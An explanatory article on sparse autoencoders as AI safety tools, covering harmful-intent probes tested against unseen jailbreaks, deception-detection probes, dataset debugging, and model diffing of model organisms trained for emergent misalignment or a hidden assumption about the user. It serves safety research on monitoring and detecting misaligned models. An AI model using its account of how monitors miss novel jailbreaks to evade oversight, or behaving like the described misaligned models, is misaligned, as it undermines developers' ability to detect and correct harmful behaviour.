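# Safety uses of sparse dictionaries that held up after the 2025 reassessment

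## What sparse dictionaries are and what the 2025 tests found

A sparse dictionary is a tool for interpreting neural networks. It converts the numbers that a network computes while processing text into a short list of components, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can name, such as Korean text, a legal citation or a request for help with a crime. AI safety researchers adopted the method because a language model's answers do not always show how the model arrived at them. With a readable list of the model's internal concepts, researchers might find a hidden objective before it did any harm. A large share of the field's effort from 2023 onwards went into the most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

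In 2025 several teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks, and the SAEs mostly did worse. Some researchers moved to other work. Others replied that the tests had used the wrong tasks, and pointed to uses where dictionaries still seemed to help: finding unexpected patterns in text, comparing two models, auditing a model for hidden objectives, and tracing the steps behind an answer.

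### Neurons, directions and the autoencoder

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for the token, often several thousand, called the activation. One can picture the activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. There is good evidence that some concepts correspond to directions in that space, with the arrow reaching further along a concept's direction when the concept is present.

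*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explained why single neurons, each of which is one number in such a list, seemed unsuitable for identifying concepts. Later evidence has partly reversed that conclusion. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues found one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suggested that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations stay distinguishable as long as few concepts are present at once.

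If that is right, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone, and an SAE attempts this in two steps. For an activation x, an encoder first computes a list z of latents:

z = σ(Ex + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and σ is the sparsity rule that leaves most latents at zero. The original rule, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. A later one, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers and zeroes the rest. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

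x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and c is another list of offsets. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a weighted sum of the directions of the few active latents. There are usually many more latents than numbers in x; Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 latents for a layer of 512 neurons. Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

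loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in the m latents, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TopK can omit the second term because it already limits how many latents are active. Training uses no labels. Afterwards, a person or another language model names a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

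A toy example shows how the loss trades reconstruction error against sparsity. Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0) for legal text, (0, 1) for Korean text and (0.6, 0.8) for DNA sequences. The rows of E equal these directions, the offsets are zero, and σ keeps only the largest latent. For x = (1.3, 1.6), the encoder's three scores are 1.3, 1.6 and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.06. Only the third is kept, so z = (0, 0, 2.06), and the decoder returns roughly (1.24, 1.65), with a squared error of about 0.006. The first two latents could have rebuilt x exactly, as 1.3 of legal text plus 1.6 of Korean, but both would have to be active. At λ = 0.1, that description has a loss of 0.29, against 0.21 for the single DNA latent. Training favours the lower-loss description, but the loss doesn't guarantee that the network uses it.

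Two variants of the SAE matter for safety work. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, so it approximates the layer's computation rather than reconstructing its activations. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary shared by several layers or by two models being compared.

### Harmful requests and 113 other tasks

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing further basic science on them. By March 2025 the team wanted to know whether this work was proving useful. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so an SAE can't be checked against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs were better than a linear probe at a practical task, recognising harmful intent in a user's prompt. A linear probe is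 a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the activation. It is "dense" when it uses all of them.

The harmful examples came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team added jailbreaks, texts designed to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful prompts. It also wrapped some prompts in instructions that made them innocuous, such as a request to count the words in the text. The training set held 4,046 examples. A separate test set held 3,850 examples from different sources, with jailbreaks and innocuous wrappings that were absent from training. The test set was the important one because a monitor in real use will face attacks that its builders never saw.

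The researchers expected SAEs to do better there because a dense probe can pick up any accidental regularity in its training data, while a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should pick up fewer such regularities.

The dense probe instead generalized better than the sparse ones. On activations from the middle of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, it scored an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. (AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) Probes on a single latent could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents fitted it and did well on fresh examples of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. The team suspected that its SAEs had been trained on too little chat data and fine-tuned them on conversations, but this closed only about half the gap to the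 dense probe.

Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information that helped the probe generalise. When the team trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x, the score on the new set dropped by 0.048, or by 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE, but barely changed on the training data. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the SAEs, because the team had used their latents to find and remove formatting quirks in the data that would otherwise have impaired the dense probe.

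Dense probes, too, can mistake benign prompts that sound alarming for harmful ones, so the dense probe's near-perfect score should not be taken as typical. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmful-request probes on a different and much smaller set of prompts. On a second benchmark, those probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound alarming.

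Harmful intent is also just one concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes much more broadly, on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether one sentence implies another. To measure what a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option, the researchers picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, first from five conventional classifiers and then from the same five plus SAE probes. They then compared the two picks on held-out data. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, which is where ready-made concepts ought to help most. Validation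 scores are a poor guide when labels are wrong or the test data has shifted, so for those conditions the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probes did worse on average.

In one test, a sparse dictionary latent that seemed to represent living rooms detected the phrase "living room" in text with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent responded to the English phrase but not at all to the French one, so its label, though reasonable, was too broad.

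The results also depended on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a prompt beat conventional methods on 2.2% of datasets. Letting them pool information from every token raised the figure to 19.6%, which looked like a real advantage until the researchers built a conventional probe that could also draw on every token. The SAE win rate then fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, lead authors Subhash and Josh wrote that this happened throughout the project. Although they had wanted the SAEs to win, promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

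### DeepMind's conclusion and the objection to it

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. They called the probing results disheartening but said those results alone would not have changed their direction. They also considered that other groups had found SAEs inadequate for probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge from models, and that the few clear successes came mostly from rather contrived settings. They thought SAEs and related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so. They also speculated that the field had over-invested in this research.

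The team still expected SAEs to be valuable in some situations, above all for exploratory debugging of mysterious failures in models, and had found them helpful for spotting faults in datasets. It listed auditing models, generating hypotheses about labelled text, and unlearning in image-generating models as "signs of life". Most of these uses involve discovering something rather than acting on a concept that somebody has already named. The team thought further SAE work was worthwhile if it addressed known defects instead of pursuing better reconstruction scores. It planned to work next on model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

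Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the probing experiment could show. Marks argued that even if an SAE split activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, a probe on a few of those latents might still generalise no better than a dense one. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, that would count against interpretability as an aid to this task, however good the SAE was.

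A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh explained how even a perfect dictionary could lose to a dense probe. The model might not represent the relevant concept at the layer under study, or the label might depend on many elementary concepts when the sparse probe can use only a few. In either case, a dense probe can add up hundreds of weak clues. Kantamneni and colleagues had acknowledged that even a model's true concepts might offer only a mild advantage.

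Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the DeepMind post and the 113-dataset paper, replied that the harmful-intent test was only part of the evidence that changed his mind. He argued that if SAEs are to be justified on practical grounds, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been satisfied with a close second place, but a wide gap suggested that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because the model has no concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

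Smith and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a dense probe on new kinds of data. Marks's objection therefore holds for the quality of the decomposition, since a dictionary can lose at probing without being wrong. But the objection is not a reason to use SAEs as classifiers, and a probe is the better starting point for monitoring a concept that can already be labeled.

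Marks did accept one kind of probing test as fair, in which people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use. Yoo and Skapars (2026) ran a similar test without an SAE in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a dense probe to detect deception in role-play scenarios and applied it to three other deception datasets, where it scored 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. They then replaced the raw activations with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which a standard calculation finds with little compute. A language model described the leading 100 components and rated how well each would carry over to new settings. A probe on the 19 best-rated ones raised the middle score from 0.71 to 0.88 and the lowest from 0.61 to 0.66. The experiment covers one model and one training set, but it gives some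 support to DeepMind's original hunch that a few interpretable directions generalise better than the full activations, although these directions did not come from a sparse dictionary.

### Testing the decomposition directly

Researchers can check directly whether SAEs find the true components only if they use artificial data, where they choose the components themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them, with some directions common and others very rare, as in real models. They then trained four leading types of SAE and gave each the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, which would normally count as a good reconstruction, but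 three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The 9% figure therefore does not describe every SAE. In an easier version of the test, where all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 out of 3,200. But with realistic frequencies, all four types captured almost only the most common directions. This is a problem for safety work, because an auditor may well be looking for a rare concept. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a theoretical analysis by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, also finds that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true components unless these are extremely sparse.

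On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with deliberately hobbled ones. In one variant each latent's direction had to stay close to the random direction it started from, so the SAE had little chance to learn what the model's concepts were. The best hobbled versions came close to the trained ones on the usual measures:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Hobbled SAE |
|---|---|---|
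| How well a written label predicts when a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying with the single best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Many of the gaps between trained and deliberately weakened SAEs were still statistically significant, so training does help. The researchers explicitly say that their result is a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs. The result does mean that a convincing label is weak evidence for a claim about a latent. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a nameable concept by chance.

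These artificial settings also bear on Marks's objection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known components and tested whether sparse probing scores correlated with the SAEs' true quality. For single components, the rank correlations were between 0.49 and 0.76, so probing scores partly reflect the quality of a decomposition. But when probes could use 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while the average match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so the scores did not separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones. The labels in this test were also built from the true components, and nobody knows whether "harmful intent" is built that way in a real model.

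Every proposed safety use raises three questions: whether the dictionary found something true, whether it beat the best simpler method, and how much compute and labour it took. Researchers can answer the first by testing whether the dictionary reveals a flaw planted in advance, or by altering the model and watching its behaviour. A plausible label is not enough. For the second, the simpler method must have received as much care as the dictionary. On the third, Korznikov and colleagues needed some 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train a single SAE for one layer of a model with about two billion parameters, not counting any time spent examining its latents. Tsatsos notes that a linear probe, by comparison, needs a few hundred labelled examples.

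## Finding unexpected patterns in labelled text

A linear probe can only detect a concept that somebody has already labelled. Someone searching a dataset for unexpected faults has no such label. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of search, even if they are poor at acting on concepts specified in advance.

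Detecting mentions of basketball players or steering a model towards flattery starts with a known concept, whereas learning what makes readers click on a headline means searching headlines and click counts for a concept that predicts clicks. That concept may be a familiar one, since researchers can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

The best-known failures all involve acting on a known concept. They include Kantamneni and colleagues' tests on 113 datasets, an attempt to remove biosecurity knowledge from a model, and an evaluation by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which prompting and fine-tuning both steered a model better than SAE latents did. The two successes that Peng and colleagues examine most closely are discovery tasks: generating hypotheses about labelled text, and working out the steps by which a model reaches an answer.

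### Explanation or sorting

Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the results were known, and the same five people wrote the hypothesis-generation paper that supplies half of their main positive evidence. The distinction's good fit with the results therefore proves little. The distinction explains the failures only if there is a reason a dictionary should do worse with a known concept.

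They suggest that classifiers do worse on latents because an SAE discards information, and DeepMind did measure this loss. But the loss affects discovery too. In the main experiment described below, replacing the original representation with SAE latents lowered the AUC by 0.08, yet the method still found more than competing methods. For steering, they point out that prompting is hard to beat because developers train language models to follow instructions, but this would count equally against any other way of steering.

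Their argument about checking is more convincing. Suppose a latent responds to only half of the headlines about protests. It would be a poor protest detector, but it can still help a researcher find the concept. The researcher can read the headlines that activate it, propose "protest" as the concept, have a language model mark every headline for that concept, and compare the marks with the clicks. This comparison doesn't use the latent, and it should show whether the proposal was wrong. Detection and steering have no such check, so the latent's errors directly affect the result.

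On this account, dictionaries should help wherever false leads are easy to reject. But checking can't recover leads that a dictionary missed, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested mostly missed rare concepts. This matters for safety work because missing a hypothesis is a more serious problem for an auditor than for a social scientist.

The distinction between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones is also not strict. Peng and colleagues cite successes with known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators and steering with better-chosen latents, and they do not rule out more. Discoveries can also be used for detection. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used SAE latents to find verbal cues of machine-written text, then built strong classifiers from those cues. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could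 accept the distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts.

### From a speech to a tested hypothesis

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, the method behind the hypothesis-generation result, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It takes a collection of texts, each with a label such as a star rating, and returns plain-language statements about what predicts the label. In one of its datasets, the texts are speeches from the US Congress of 2005 to 2007 and the label is the speaker's party.

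The researchers first cut long speeches into ten-sentence excerpts, using 114,000 for training and holding out 12,000 for the final test. An OpenAI model then converted each excerpt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises the whole text. Unlike an SAE trained on the activations of a model under investigation, an SAE trained on embeddings describes the texts and not how that model works. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues had already trained SAEs on embeddings of astrophysics and computer science abstracts in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

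Next, Movva and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings, with 4,096 latents and at most 32 active for any excerpt. A larger SAE tends to learn finer concepts. On restaurant reviews, a very small one might have a single latent for price, while one twice the size might have separate latents for high and low prices.

The party labels came in only at the selection step. Let Z be the table of latent values, with one row per excerpt and one column per latent, and let y be the list of labels. For a numerical label, the method looks for the weights β that minimise

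(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₘ|)

where N is the number of texts and m the number of latents. For a yes-or-no label such as party, a logistic regression loss replaces the first term. The second term pushes most weights to exactly zero. The researchers adjusted λ until exactly 20 latents kept a weight, and these became the candidates.

To label a candidate latent, the researchers gave GPT-4o ten excerpts that activated it strongly and ten that activated it weakly, and had the model describe what set the strong ones apart. They did this three times. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, then applied each description to 200 further excerpts, and the researchers kept the description that best matched the latent's activity. For one latent, that description was "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'".

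For the final test, GPT-4o-mini read the held-out excerpts and marked which of the 20 descriptions applied to each. The researchers fitted a regression that predicted party from all 20 marks, and counted a description as significant if its p-value was below 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). The phrase met this threshold, and excerpts containing it were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican than those without it. Used alone, it predicted party with an AUC of only 0.53. Together these figures imply that the phrase is informative but occurs in only about one excerpt in twenty.

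A bad description can spoil a good latent, and Movva and colleagues proved a bound on the damage. Let S be the gap in the average label between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, for labels between 0 and 1. Then

S(description) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(description false), P(latent silent))

Precision here means how often the latent is active when the description is true, and recall means how often the description is true when the latent is active. Suppose a latent has a gap of 0.30, and the latent is inactive and the description false for 95% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, δ is about 0.11 and the description must have a gap of at least 0.19. If they are both 0.7, δ is about 0.32 and the bound does not guarantee any gap. Most of the gaps the team found on headlines were below 0.2, so the held-out test is necessary.

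### How it compared with other methods

Movva and colleagues ran the same procedure on 200,000 Yelp restaurant reviews and 8,800 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Upworthy had shown different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers, so the subject of the article can't explain why one headline in a pair won. The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups the embeddings into topics and has a language model label each group. NLParam trains a small network to predict the label and has a language model repeatedly propose and test descriptions of the network's neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples, asks it for hypotheses, then asks for new ones based on the examples it gets wrong.

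Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many were significant, with the accuracy of all 20 together in brackets. For the reviews, accuracy is R², the share of variation in ratings that the hypotheses account for.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Congress | Total of 60 | Time and cost, Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (AUC 0.69) | 15 (R² 0.76) | 15 (AUC 0.70) | 45 | 18 min, $1.29 |
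| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | 905 min, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | 3 min, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | 575 min, $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs' advantage was largest on headlines, where those expressing surprise or shock tended to get more clicks and those asking the reader a question tended to get fewer. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, but it relied partly on hypotheses that nearly restate the rating, such as disappointment with the overall experience. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

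NLParam and HypoGeniC are expensive because a language model has to read every training text, often several times. Even on Congress, where the researchers limited both to 20,000 excerpts, they took 30 to 50 times as long as HypotheSAEs. BERTopic was the cheapest, but HypotheSAEs cost $0.15 on Congress and still produced 14 significant hypotheses when the researchers generated only one description per latent and did not check it. The comparison was not quite fair because HypoGeniC by default used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, while HypotheSAEs used the stronger GPT-4o to name its latents.

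The team also tested the method on data with known answers. They labelled Wikipedia articles as positive if they belonged to any of five topics, hid the topics, and had each method try to recover them. HypotheSAEs matched the true topics with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.58, compared with 0.48 for BERTopic and 0.15 for the other two methods. On congressional bills, its lead over BERTopic was smaller, at 0.67 to 0.65. The topics were the most common ones in each collection, so the test doesn't address the concern about rare concepts.

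An earlier study of Congress had listed 300 short phrases typical of one party or the other. Those phrases alone predicted party with an AUC of 0.61, and adding 33 significant hypotheses from a larger run of HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 remained significant after the researchers controlled for the phrases. This is good evidence that an SAE can find new patterns that word counts miss.

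### Language-model agents in 2026

A method that relies on language models throughout has since outperformed HypotheSAEs. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) introduces ExperiGen, a system of two agents. One proposes a hypothesis, and the other decides what to measure, writes and runs the statistical tests, and reports the results so that the first can revise or drop the hypothesis.

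ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted labels more accurately than those of HypotheSAEs on all ten tasks. With GPT-4o making the final predictions, ExperiGen scored 79.4% to HypotheSAEs' 73.9% on congressional speeches, 70% to 61.9% on headlines, and 77.5% to 59.2% on which arguments change people's minds on Reddit. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses by hand rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20% to 25% for earlier methods.

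Some of that gap comes from the choice of tasks. Five of the ten have fewer than 1,000 examples, which is very little for training an SAE, and the gap on Congress, with 40,000 training speeches, was among the smallest. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of discovery, because a model can guess correctly about a headline without helping a researcher learn what makes headlines work. GPT-4o, asked to reason and answer without any hypotheses, beat HypotheSAEs on eight of the ten tasks when the test data resembled the training data.

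The more serious problem is that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" looked Republican because Republicans held the majority in the sessions that supplied 95% of the speeches. Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase marks the majority party, whichever party that is. ExperiGen initially found the same correlation with Republicans, but its proposing agent then suggested the session as a possible cause. Once the other agent controlled for session, the phrase no longer predicted party. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the association reversed.

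This weakens the argument that checking makes up for unreliable latents. The held-out test confirmed a real association, but it used speeches from the same Congress as the training set, so it could not separate party from majority status. Researchers can still correct for this when using an SAE. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a version of HypotheSAEs that accounts for such background variables when selecting latents. But the researcher has to name the variables, whereas ExperiGen's agent identified the session as a relevant variable on its own.

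Sengupta and colleagues ran their agents on Qwen3-32B, an open model far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models would probably widen the agents' lead over HypotheSAEs, because an agent can use better reasoning to form better hypotheses. HypotheSAEs uses a language model only to describe latents and mark texts, and those steps already lost no accuracy on Congress. The SAE is probably still cheaper on very large collections. Movva and colleagues estimated that either of the language-model methods they compared with HypotheSAEs would need more than $500 and 78 hours to process all 200,000 Yelp reviews, while HypotheSAEs would need about $1 and 20 minutes. ExperiGen also uses a language model to mark the texts for any feature that a simple program can't compute.

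### Faults in safety data

The same approach is useful for safety because developers train and test models on labelled text that may contain unintended patterns. For example, developers shape a model's behaviour using human-feedback data, which records which of two answers people preferred. Peng and colleagues describe a study in which Movva and colleagues looked for SAE latents that predicted these preferences. Movva's team found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that stressed environmental sustainability. A developer who trained on those choices without checking for such patterns could teach a model to be toxic.

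Researchers can also search classifiers for faults. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that ranks latents by the classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them, so users can start with concepts that tend to accompany mistakes.

DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment is the clearest safety example. Before the final comparison of probes, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents whose average activity differed most between harmful prompts from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. The team read the prompts and found that all the harmful ones were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. The sets also differed in whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe trained on this data could have scored well by detecting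 punctuation, and a monitor built on it might have missed a harmful request phrased as a question, so the team made the formatting uniform. They were not sure they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, without reading the data by hand.

Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs to find bad labels and accidental patterns like DeepMind's question marks, but simpler methods gave similar results. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single latent was about as accurate as the official labels, because so many of those labels were wrong. One simpler method was to train an ordinary linear probe, run it over a large body of general text, and read the passages with the highest scores. If the probe has learned to recognise question marks, those passages will be full of questions.

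Smith and colleagues thought this would probably have worked on their data too. The faults in their data were also easy to find. Counting how often each character appears in the two sets would have exposed the question marks with very little effort. Debugging a dataset is clearly a discovery task, so the fact that a task involves discovering rather than acting isn't enough to show that a dictionary is worth using.

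Because the aim is to inspect the data, the SAE need not belong to the model that the developer plans to monitor. Smith and colleagues suggest using a smaller model that already has public SAEs. Looking through their latents takes little effort and may reveal a pattern that nobody thought to count. However, neither team's results justify training a new SAE to find faults of this kind.

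## Describing how two models' answers differ

When a developer updates a model, standard tests show how its scores have changed but can miss changes that nobody thought to test for. Model diffing is the search for such differences between two models. One method is to give both models the same prompts, label each answer with the model that wrote it, and look for patterns in the answers that predict the label. This is the kind of search SAEs seemed best suited to, and the SAE again need not have been trained on either model.

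### A third model as reader

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed the answers through a "reader", a separate language model used only to supply activations. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, because the company Goodfire had already published an SAE for it with 65,536 latents.

The method counts a latent as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. It then compares how often each latent is present in the two models' answers. If a latent for offers of further help is present in 600 of one model's 1,000 answers and 150 of the other's, the difference is 45 percentage points. The researchers kept up to 200 latents with the largest differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, relabelled them from example texts, much as in HypotheSAEs, then merged the labels into at most ten hypotheses. Finally, a language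 model judge marked whether each answer had the property described by the hypothesis.

The team first tried the method on texts with known differences, such as answers that one model had written in different tones. A grader scored each of the top five latents 1 if it matched the true difference and 0.5 if it was related to it. The latents averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for film genres. But GPT-5, when simply asked to describe the main difference between the two sets of texts, scored 0.78 for tones and 0.90 for genres.

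On real models, a method using only language models also found some of the SAE method's most striking results. For example, both methods found that Grok-4 ended answers with an offer of further help 46 points more often than any of the other frontier models tested. The SAE hypotheses showed larger differences on average. More of them passed the judge's check when one model was compared with many, but about as many passed with either method when only two models were compared.

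### Listing and clustering differences

The competing approach goes back to *VibeCheck* (2024), in which Dunlap and colleagues used a language model to propose qualitative differences between models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues improved this approach and tested it against the SAE method.

In their version, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences. The method replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then embeds and clusters the descriptions, and Gemini summarises each cluster as one hypothesis. The method attributes each hypothesis to the model that most of the cluster's descriptions originally referred to, and discards the cluster if that majority is below 65%.

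Kempf and colleagues also adjusted the SAE method. They gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer, because the meaning of "Yes, you should do it" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one. They raised the number of hypotheses from 10 to 40 to be closer to the output of the language-model method.

Both methods generated hypotheses from answers to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers then tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge (again Gemini 2.5 Flash) decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that it could not choose. The judge did not know which model the hypothesis named, and the order of the answers was random. Let J be 1 if the judge picked the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picked the other, and 0 if it picked neither. For n pairs,

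frequency = (number of pairs with J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of pairs with J = 1) / (number of pairs with J ≠ 0)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up, and accuracy measures how reliably it identifies the right model when it does. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

One hypothesis was that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. Its reported scores correspond to the judge picking a model in 57 of the 500 pairs, and picking the preview in 55 of those, so the frequency is 57/500 = 11.4% and the accuracy is 55/57 = 96.5%. Jiang and colleagues' measure was closer to a single score, (55 − 2)/500 = 0.106. A hypothesis that applied to all 500 pairs but was right only 55% of the time would score about the same, although it would give very little information about any given answer.

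### Three pairs of models

Two of the three comparisons used model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw. The first was Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model trained further on risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. The second was Gemma 2 9B, trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The third comparison was between the two Gemini versions, whose differences nobody had documented. The table gives some of the hypotheses.

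| Model | Method | Hypothesis | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen | Language model | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Trained Qwen | Language model | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Trained Qwen | Language model | Makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% |
| Trained Qwen | SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or harmful advice, often with too much confidence | 17.2% | 96.5% |
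| Trained Qwen | SAE | Promotes aggressive growth strategies, often in business | 3.4% | 82.4% |
| Trained Gemma | Language model | Makes up facts | 26.5% | 72.0% |
| Trained Gemma | SAE | Repeats itself or writes nonsense | 7.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini preview | Language model | Uses tables to organise information | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Gemini preview | SAE | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters to draw tables | 9.2% | 95.7% |
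| Gemini preview | SAE | Uses more mathematical symbols and units | 18.8% | 78.7% |
| Gemini stable | Language model | Prefers continuous narrative | 15.6% | 84.6% |

Both methods found Qwen's harmful advice. The SAE version of the hypothesis applied to five times as many pairs, probably because its wording also covers advice that is merely odd or overconfident. Only the language-model method detected that training had cut the average answer from 495.8 tokens to 68.1, though simply counting tokens would also have revealed this. The SAE method does not measure length directly because it records only whether a latent was active anywhere in an answer. The drop in length may also have distorted its other comparisons, since a latent has far fewer chances to become active in a shorter answer.

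Neither method found Gemma's assumption that the user was a woman, but both found side effects of the training, including shorter answers and repetition. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model made the assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, then checked whether WildChat prompts also brought it out. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to. They sampled 200 answers from each model to each of those prompts, and fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a woman. The trained model did so no more often than the original. A larger search found 513 suitable prompts and gave the same result, so the answers contained almost no evidence of the flaw for either method to find.

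Both methods detected that the preview Gemini used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% of answers. The SAE method also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, which the other method's output only implied. Equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1% of answers.

### A near tie and its cost

Averaged over all hypotheses, both methods were more than 87% accurate on Qwen and Gemma. On Gemini, the SAE method was more accurate, at 72.3% to 63.4%. Neither method consistently led in frequency or in how interesting other language models rated its hypotheses. The methods differed most clearly in their level of description. On a scale from 1 for individual tokens to 5 for broad behaviour, the language-model hypotheses averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 and the SAE hypotheses between 2.4 and 3.5.

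Lower-level descriptions are useful for things like table syntax, because a short program can count them, but they are less useful for a safety reviewer. For example, one SAE hypothesis was that Qwen used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences encouraging harmful actions. The reviewer needs to know about the harm, but has to pick it out from a remark about grammar.

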